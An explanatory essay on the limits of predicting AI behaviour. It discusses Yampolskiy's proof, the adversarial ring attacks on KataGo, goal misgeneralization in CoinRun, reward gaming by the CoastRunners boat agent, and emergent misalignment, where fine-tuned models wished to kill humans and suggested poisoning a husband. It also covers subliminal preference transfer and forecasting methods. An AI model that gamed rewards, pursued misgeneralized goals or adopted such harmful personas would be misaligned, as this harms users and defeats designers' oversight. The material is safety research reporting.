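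A surprising move also means something different depending on which of the two players made it. If Deep Blue plays a move that you thought was poor, its search rated that move above the one you favoured, which is evidence that the move is better than you thought. If RandomBlue plays it, you learn nothing about the move and can expect the game to end early. Anyone who gave AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move the benefit of the doubt was treating it like a move by Deep Blue, and was right to. Samuel may have reasoned the same way when he called his program's twenty-fifth move against Nealey a masterstroke, but that move was a blunder. The inference depends on having good grounds for thinking that the program plays well in positions of that kind.

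### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to turn Vinge's principle into a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its ultimate goals. The proof applies to a superintelligence and proceeds by contradiction:

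1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

The proof depends on steps 2 and 3, and on what "can" means in them. It does not use Rice's theorem or computational irreducibility, two results about programs in general that Yampolskiy mentions beforehand.

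The first case is slow calculation. In the early 1950s Turing worked out the moves of a chess program by hand, following its rules exactly, so he could have announced each move in advance. A reader of Arbital's article asks whether anyone could do the same with Deep Blue, given enough paper. In principle someone could, but at one position a minute, a single second of Deep Blue's search would take about 380 years. Someone who did this would make the same decisions as Deep Blue, so step 2 holds, but few people would call her as good at chess, because chess games are timed. If being smart includes being fast, step 3 fails for her, and the proof shows only that nobody can predict a superintelligence by unaided thought in time for the prediction to be useful. That is still a serious limitation, close to Wiener's worry about understanding a machine too late.

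A designer can also predict every decision of a deterministic program by running a copy, even if she doesn't know how the pieces move. Step 3 then fails again, unless we count the designer and her copy together as one highly capable agent. Arbital's version of the principle avoids this by requiring that the prediction be made "without machine aid". That restriction is sensible for a claim about minds, but designers do have machines. In practice, a copy needs the exact inputs, which the designer of the warehouse robot usually lacked. It also shows the next action but not what will follow from it. If the system works on something for weeks, the designer would also have to copy the part of the world it is responding to.

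Even without a full copy of a program, a machine can predict many of its moves using an approximation that takes little compute. The attack on the Go program KataGo, described below, relied on such an approximation.

The proof also allows for predicting some decisions. A chess novice can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and anyone can predict a move when only one is legal. Someone who predicts 99 moves out of 100 can still be a far weaker player than the program, because the hundredth may decide the game. So a person could, without contradiction, predict nearly everything a superintelligence does. Yampolskiy partly agrees, saying that unpredictability does not rule out statistical forecasts that are better than random. A designer may care about only a few decisions, such as whether a system stops when she tells it to, and the proof does not establish whether those are predictable.

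Finally, in some domains nobody can be superhuman. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Silver and colleagues note that every game of perfect information has an optimal value function, which gives the outcome from any position if both sides play perfectly. A person can work this function out for noughts and crosses, but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible board positions. Step 4 doesn't apply to noughts and crosses. You may still fail to predict the exact move, because several moves can be equally good, but no unexpected move will make you lose.

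Arbital adds that this holds only while the player is confined to the board. The machine playing the game is a physical object in a much more complicated world, and a sufficiently capable program might use the machine to send radio signals, for example. Thompson's tone detector gives this idea some support, because it relied on parts of the chip that weren't connected to its output.

### Unpredictable for other reasons

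Unpredictable behaviour does not imply superior intelligence. Ofria's digital organisms baffled him even though they were not intelligent, and RandomBlue is as hard to predict as Deep Blue. Arbital notes that a system may be less competent than humans overall while searching a part of the solution space that humans find hard to handle, and that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description.

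The other extreme is what Arbital calls strong uncontainability, in which the system uses facts that the observer doesn't have. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would not think of an air conditioner. Even if she saw a sketch of one, she would not recognise it as a solution, because she wouldn't know the physics that explains why it works. AlphaGo's odd moves were much easier to deal with, since Go professionals knew all the rules and could study what happened next.

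Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system being predicted. The rule fits Ofria's organisms poorly and KataGo even worse.

A guarantee can cover every action a system might take, even if nobody can predict which one it will take. Nobody can predict the next move of a good chess program, but the move is sure to be legal if the program generates only legal moves and then chooses among them. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make it impossible for AI to be 100% safe therefore does not follow from the proof. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose verifying what the system is trying to do instead of how it behaves in each situation. Either approach may prove too difficult for a powerful learned system, but showing that would require a different argument.

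### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. In 2022 it was the strongest one publicly available. Its developers had good reason to expect it to win, because its objective was to win games, enthusiasts and professionals had been using it since 2019, and no human could match it. Its network estimates the chance of winning from any position and proposes moves, and a tree search then examines possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

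In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the attacker looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by putting the position into KataGo's network and sampling a move from the output. This skipped KataGo's own search, so the predictions were rough but took little compute. The researchers could run the network on any position but could not see its weights. They started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

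The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It won because of how the game was scored. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while a few of the attacker's stray stones remained in territory that a human would have awarded to KataGo. Under the scoring rules that KataGo had been trained and set up to use, that territory counted for nobody, so the attacker was ahead on points when it passed too.

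A sceptic could dismiss this as a quirk of the rules, so the researchers patched KataGo to stop it from passing while passing could still change the result. The first attacker lost its next 1,000 games. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program.

The second attacker beat KataGo at Go. It encouraged KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it all at once. Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. At 4,096 visits per move, where Wang and colleagues judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. The unpatched version still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

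The attacker is a bad Go player, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the same attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. People have since used the ring attack against several other strong Go programs.

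KataGo's own forecasts were as wrong as its developers' would have been. For most of a typical lost game, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring. KataGo was by far the better player by any ordinary measure, whereas Yampolskiy's rule of thumb would lead us to expect the surprised side to be the weaker one.

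### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never won against the new network, and it won none of 50 games at a modest search setting. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

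Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined whether a better defence was available. They attacked later versions of Wu's network, which had received more than twice as much of this practice, and built two new defences. For the first, they trained an attacker and a defender in alternation for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. For the second, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which starts from small neighbouring patches and combines them. They made this change because Wu had suggested that the convolutional network might be learning a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups.

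Here is how newly trained attackers did against each defence:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
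| Nine alternating rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, apparently planning to capture one back. But the recapture would have repeated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and the attacker used the turn KataGo lost to revive a group of stones that had been as good as dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule prohibits.

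The vision transformer's result rules out Wu's explanation, at least in its simple form. The original ring attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one without further training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program whose only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does is unlikely to explore such positions. They have not tested this, and a much deeper transformer might do better.

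Each of the defences made attacks take more computing, and an attacker can stall when the defender searches deeply enough (the 4% in the table). Defending against any one known attack took little computing, but the defences did not carry over to variations. A slightly longer ring, or a different arrangement of stones inside it, was enough to bring back the losses, although a human who has seen the trick once finds all these versions about equally easy to handle. In the alternating scheme, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues think that more efficient ways of finding attacks might eventually make a full defence possible.

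### When a forecast of the result deserves confidence

KataGo had the right objective, and nothing in the ring games suggests that it was aiming at anything but a win. The prediction that it would try to win was correct throughout. The mistake was to infer that it would succeed, which also requires evidence of competence from the kind of situation being forecast.

For ordinary opponents, the evidence was and still is excellent. If one opponent in a thousand used the ring attack against an undefended KataGo, its overall loss rate would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody glancing at its record would notice. But against that one opponent, the forecast that KataGo will win would nearly always be wrong. A long record therefore justifies much less confidence when someone chooses the cases to make the system fail, and years of public use do not replace a deliberate search.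 Wang and colleagues had found no earlier use of these weaknesses, although many people had played against KataGo or used it to analyse their games.

Tseng and colleagues propose three measures of how worrying the results of a search for failures are: whether the system makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing an attacker needs to learn to beat it, and whether it can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. KataGo did badly on the first measure but rather better on the other two after the defences, which is some reason to expect good results against an attacker with little computing power. A forecast that specifies the opponent's resources is much easier to defend than one that only predicts a win.

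Confidence can also come from limits on what anyone could do, whatever their ability. A competent adult who plays noughts and crosses against a superintelligence can expect a draw. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument that we know the rules of chemistry well enough to say that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. These forecasts don't require an estimate of the system's competence, but they do require the rules to be complete. The passing trick worked because KataGo's scoring rules did not match its users' idea of when a game was over.

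Predicting the result is also enough only if the result is all the designer cares about. In chess and Go, a win counts the same however the player got there. Elsewhere, Yampolskiy notes, there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority are unsafe or have harmful side effects. The warehouse manager may correctly predict that the aisle will be clear by six in the morning without predicting that the robot will stack the boxes against the fire door.

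## Why the training objective does not settle what is learned

KataGo's aim matched what its developers rewarded, but designers can't usually count on such a close match between objective and aim. Training compares policies only by their scores in the training situations. If two policies score equally there, the objective does not favour either, however differently they would act elsewhere. This problem is called *underdetermination*. The warehouse robot, with its three possible aims, was an example.

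Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set the problem out formally. Let D be the training situations and s the score. Suppose that one setting of a network's weights computes the function f₁ and another computes f₂. Things can go wrong if

s(f₁, D) ≈ s(f₂, D), and both are high, but f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x) for situations x outside D.

The function that training produces depends partly on random factors, such as the starting weights, and partly on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a given network and training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others. Neither is part of the objective.

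### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on randomly generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so the agent would earn the same reward whether it learned to reach the coin or to go right.

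The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, because coins often lie in its path.

"Go right" is a guess about what the agent had learned, and "go to the wall" would fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and continued through it every time, which favours "go right". But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the policy during training, gave different results. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made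 no discernible difference to them. So the policy and the critic learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained on the same levels with the same reward.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A policy that only goes right picks up a misplaced coin a little more than half the time, so it would lose a bit less than half its reward on those levels, or about 1% overall. That difference was enough to separate the two policies, but a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. And a designer who hasn't thought of the coin's position as a possible cue has no reason to vary it.

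In another of their mazes, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward did not favour colour over shape, and it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted the agent's choice without testing it.

Training can produce an unintended policy even if that policy scores slightly lower in training than the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training had contained evidence against this, since apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent that overvalued shields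 still scored well enough over 25 steps that training did not correct it.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

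The boat agent and the CoinRun agent are both skilled at something nobody wanted, but they fail in different ways. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by checking the training reward while the behaviour is going wrong. The circling boat scores highly, so this is specification gaming, a fault in the score as written. The CoinRun agent scores nothing when it runs past the coin, although the reward was exactly what the designers meant. This is *goal misgeneralization*. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the system could still carry out the intended task in the new situation, but that its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. An agent that merely gets stuck, as one of theirs did when they flipped its view upside down, doesn't count because it has lost its competence.

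The two failures need different fixes. Raising the coin's value from 10 points to 1,000 would not help, because the agent would still earn the points by going right. More training with the same reward would only make the boat better at circling. The boat's designers have to change the reward or train the agent without one, for instance by having it imitate human players, as OpenAI suggested.

Changing the reward is hard because a designer who writes an approximate one can't generally assume that a higher score is harmless. DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's points as a shaping reward, which is a bonus given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and explains that such bonuses can change which policy is best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a more general result about pairs of rewards, calling a pair unhackable if a policy change that raises one can never lower the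 other. If the policies considered include every way of choosing actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. Useful unhackable pairs can exist when the set of policies is restricted.

Which of the two failures has occurred also depends on the reward the designer wrote. Suppose the CoinRun reward had been 10 points for touching the right-hand wall, on the same levels. Training could have produced the same agent, which would still ignore misplaced coins, but the failure would then be a misspecified reward. An auditor who has only the finished policy can't tell which failure occurred.

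### Insecure code

A language model has to respond to far more kinds of situation than any training set can cover, so policies have more room to differ. For example, Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large model from DeepMind, ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression containing them. When they gave it 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before answering. All ten dialogues fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

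In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported a much stranger case. They had been *fine-tuning* language models, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), their dataset contained 6,000 requests for code, each followed by a response with a security flaw that the response didn't mention. After fine-tuning on these, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked what it wished for, it answered that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it, and it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*.

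Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given that April, reported that the misalignment did not appear when the training responses contained secure code. It was also essentially absent when the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as teaching. This second control is more informative because the model still learned to write flawed code, and only the deception of the user was missing. A jailbroken model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, behaved quite differently from the model trained on insecure code, which still refused most harmful requests.

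Evans's tentative explanation is a form of underdetermination. On this account, a well-meaning assistant would rarely slip flawed code to a novice and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Malice confined to coding would fit the data equally well, but every example shows bad behaviour, so none trains the model to behave well elsewhere, just as no CoinRun level trained the agent to seek the coin itself. The spread is uneven, and Evans reports more misaligned answers when the team put ordinary questions in a format resembling the coding prompts. Because the researchers trained the bad coding on purpose, the case is not specification gaming and not quite goal misgeneralization, though they did not choose how far the behaviour would spread.

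The researchers had not foreseen the effect either. They found it while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". Evans ended his talk by asking whether anyone could predict such effects. The belief that training generalises in odd ways is compatible with almost any odd result, so people who already held it could claim to have expected something of the kind. But it gave them no reason to think that undisclosed flaws would have this effect and requested ones would not.

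### How often it happens

In the original experiment, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48, while the unmodified model almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked the eight questions after the fact, to show interesting behaviour. The 48 questions were fixed in advance, so the lower rate is the better estimate. It is still a large change for a model whose new training data contained only code.

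Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and each dataset produced broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than blatantly wrong advice. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave a reasoning model higher marks for wrong answers. A mark carries very little information, as Turing had noted of rewards and punishments, and certainly not enough to specify broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may be drawing on something the model already represents.

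To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They compared these features before and after fine-tuning and found the ten, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest one a toxic persona. Adding it to the normal GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice mostly selects a character that the model learned long before. The selection is easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training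 on insecure code.

The effect is far from universal, however. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. They scored 720 sentence completions per model from 0 to 10 and looked for a significant difference between the secure-code and insecure-code versions. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with one seed.

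Those three cases directly illustrate the role of chance in Shah and colleagues' account, since the data and training recipe were the same both times. But they are weaker evidence than a count of significant and non-significant results suggests. In one run of Llama-3.1-70B, the insecure version scored 0.99 points worse than the secure one, which was not statistically significant, while a difference of 1.02 points for Qwen3-235B was. Some of the apparent disagreement between seeds is probably noise.

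Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment results from overtraining, because models had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. A developer could therefore avoid it by stopping early, but the safe stopping point varied from step 8 to step 36 of 40. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer would have to test each run. Evans had reported that the gap between the secure and insecure models opens very early and grows gradually. The two accounts may be compatible, since a small gap can exist for some time before a test of this size detects it.

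Two further doubts concern the measurements. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which insecure code written for teaching raised misalignment, and the paper's own ratings failed to separate that condition from ordinary insecure code. The clear difference that Betley's team found between the two may therefore not hold outside OpenAI's models. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model appeared misaligned under the usual test after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. After reviewing the responses, the post concludes that many of those counted as misaligned were not examples of emergent misalignment.

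### Preferences hidden in numbers

A careful developer would find flaws in the insecure code, but may find none in the data used for *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described later in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains the standard set-up. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love owls and then has it continue short sequences of numbers. A student model, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, trains only on those sequences. Afterwards, the student names owls when asked about animals.

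The objective here is as plain as it could be. For each prompt x and the teacher's continuation z, training minimises

L(θ) = −E[log p(z | x)],

where p is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to that continuation. The formula rewards predicting numbers and contains nothing about owls. Presumably the instruction slightly skews which numbers the teacher produces, and the easiest way for a near-identical student to match the skew is to change in the way that the instruction changed the teacher.

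In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose "cat" in 3.1% of responses before training and in 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. After training on numbers from a teacher with no preference, it chose "cat" in 2.9%, so the number task itself did not cause the increase.

Transfer is also unreliable. With the usual method, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans". This is somewhat reassuring for developers worried about elaborate hidden views, but the same paper develops a stronger method of transfer. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher produces answers to ordinary instructions instead of numbers.

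### Forecasting from the training data

If reading the data can't reveal the effect, a developer could train the model to find out, but that is slow and creates the model the developer wanted to avoid. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a shortcut called Manipulating Data Features (MDF). It relies on *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for every word or word fragment it reads.

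To use MDF, the developer first runs the model, before any fine-tuning, on each of the n examples in the new dataset. At each layer l, the method takes the hidden state hᵢ at the last word fragment of example i and averages over the dataset:

h̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

The developer then asks the same model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?" While the model processes the question, the method adds the average to its activations a at every layer:

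ã = a + α h̄

The coefficient α sets how strongly the data can influence the answer. Without changing any weights, the developer samples answers repeatedly and calculates the share that name, for example, a panda. That share is the forecast of how often the model would name a panda after fine-tuning.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this on datasets that carried a hidden preference but no visible mention of its target. Searching for keywords and asking GPT-4o to judge the data both failed to reveal anything. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B:

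| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MDF forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The forecast for Reagan correctly predicted a rise, but only to 22%, and the trained model names Reagan almost every time. The forecast for New York got the direction wrong and was out by 80 percentage points. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference also cut the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the bias did not cause most of the fall. MDF may have picked up the bias and missed a much larger effect of fine-tuning. Even if this explains the error, the forecast would have misled a developer who wanted to know what the model would do after training.

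The researchers also did not fix α beforehand. They tried values between 0 and 8 and reported the "best result" as the prediction. If "best" meant closest to the truth, these results would not be predictions, because choosing the closest one requires knowing the outcome.

Their other results suggest a less damaging reading, since they seem to have reported the highest forecast in the range, which doesn't require knowing the true figure. When they forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the true figure for one dataset was 44.85%. Setting α to 1 gave a forecast of 46.90% and setting it to 2 gave 52.10%, and they reported 52.10%. For a second dataset, they again reported the higher figure when a lower one was nearer the truth.

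But under this rule the highest value can never be below the starting rate, because the range starts at zero, where the method leaves the model unchanged. If they followed the same rule for New York, MDF could not have forecast a fall, whatever the data contained. They also treat changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varies with the model and the task.

MDF does detect a real signal. With the Reagan data, adding the average raised the preference and subtracting it lowered it, even when the average came from only four examples. This held until larger values of α reduced the output to nonsense. On one of the safety datasets, however, subtracting the average raised the unsafe rate at least as much as adding it did, so it is hard to attribute the rise to what the model would learn from the data. These results are too weak to call MDF a prediction method, and it is better described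 as a low-compute screening test for a preference that the developer already suspects. To show that it forecasts rates, the researchers would have to choose α on some datasets and then state the predicted rates for others before training on them.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a trait instead of a dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers run a model with an instruction to be evil and again with an instruction to be kind, then take the difference between its activations. This difference is a direction that represents evil in that model, and a developer could measure whether new training data pushes along it. MDF doesn't need opposite instructions and can use the data as it is, but its average mixes everything the examples have in common. A persona vector is more specific, but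 a developer has to choose the trait first.

Li and colleagues doubt that any single direction accounts for emergent misalignment. They compared directions extracted from models that had become misaligned on different datasets. The direction from medical advice was very similar to the one from financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. When they rewrote advice datasets as code, or code datasets as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, which fits poorly with the idea that bad data simply activates an evil character.

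Their own predictor is a prompt's distance from the training data. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it comes from the best layer in each case and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for an evil answer. The measure predicts where misalignment will show up if it occurs, but not whether it will occur, which a developer deciding whether to use a dataset would want to know first.

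Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Alignment Forecasting* and test their answer more strictly. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. For each combination of model, dataset and behaviour, a forecaster has to give the probability that the behaviour will increase significantly, by more than it would drift after harmless fine-tuning. They built their forecaster on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets that had not been used to build it.

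Leading language models forecast poorly when given only examples from the data. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, which measures how often a forecaster ranks a case where the behaviour appeared above one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task up. A language model inspects the dataset, and the system then scores how coherently the data pushes towards the behaviour in question and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how common the behaviour was after earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already shows it. This method reached 0.801. Its probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so always predicting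 22% would give an error of about 0.17. The method improves on that baseline, but hardly by enough to justify approving a dataset on the basis of its forecasts.

The formula relies far more on the general score than on the specific one, so the forecaster is better at identifying a corrupting dataset than at predicting from the data which behaviour will result. Chen and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for what a model does in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, misalignment usually fell on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit was unclear in simulated conversations.

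The method depends on a language model reading the data, so it would presumably miss a preference hidden in number sequences, which is the case MDF was meant for. But MDF needs access to a model's internal activations, which outsiders don't have for commercial models.

Both methods also need someone to name the behaviour first. A developer checking the insecure code in 2024 would have had to think to ask whether training on it would make the model advocate enslaving people. Chen and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, training a forecaster to predict whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, and testing it on kinds of misbehaviour left out of its training.

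## What can be proved about a trained network

Forecasts made from training data can be badly wrong, so a developer might reasonably ask for a proof instead. Researchers have mostly proved narrow properties of small networks. Two results about computer programs, Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, describe real limits, but neither rules out a proof about one fixed network with bounded inputs. People who doubt that proof can go much further often cite these results.

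### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied sets of whole numbers that a computer program can list, possibly without ever stopping. Rice proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether the set it lists has a given property, such as containing the number 7. Any method will fail to finish or give a wrong answer for at least one program. This holds for every property that some of these sets have and others lack.

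No general method can tell whether a program will print the number 7. If one existed, we could use it to tell whether any program A finishes. We would write a new program that runs A with its output hidden and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when A finishes, so checking whether it prints 7 would tell us whether A finishes. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that.

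Rice also showed that a computer can eventually list every program that prints 7, by running all programs side by side and noting each one that does. But it can't produce a complete list of the programs that never print 7. If printing 7 stands for misbehaviour, a general procedure can eventually detect every program that misbehaves, but none can certify every program that doesn't.

Rice's theorem is about general methods, though people often omit this. Rice wrote that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions". Yampolskiy quotes Rahwan and Cebrian's claim that there are fundamental limits to verifying that "a particular piece of code" will always behave well unless we execute it. The theorem doesn't show that, because a proof about one piece of code needs only a method that works for that piece. Executing the code wouldn't show that it always behaves well either, since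 each run covers only one input. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified.

Always finishing is not enough to exempt networks from Rice's theorem. Rice showed that it still holds for programs that return a value for every input, and even for a narrower class in which every loop has a limit fixed before it begins.

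A network is different because it accepts only a bounded range of inputs. A network that reads five 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. In principle, someone could run it on every input and check whether any output breaks the rule. No computer could finish the job, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, which a cleverer method might reduce.

Some systems that contain a network are harder to prove things about. An AI agent that writes programs, runs them and saves files could carry out any computation if it had unlimited time and storage. So no general method can decide what every such agent will eventually do, although it may still be possible to prove some properties of a particular agent.

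### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if even someone who knows its rules and starting state exactly cannot predict its behaviour without almost as many steps of computation as the system itself takes. Eclipses are reducible in this sense, because an astronomer can calculate the date of one without simulating every second until then.

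Irreducibility matters little for a single output of a network, because running the network once is quick. Verification is hard because there are so many possible inputs. Irreducibility could matter more over a long sequence of actions, where each action changes the policy's next input, though even then a designer rarely needs to predict every detail.

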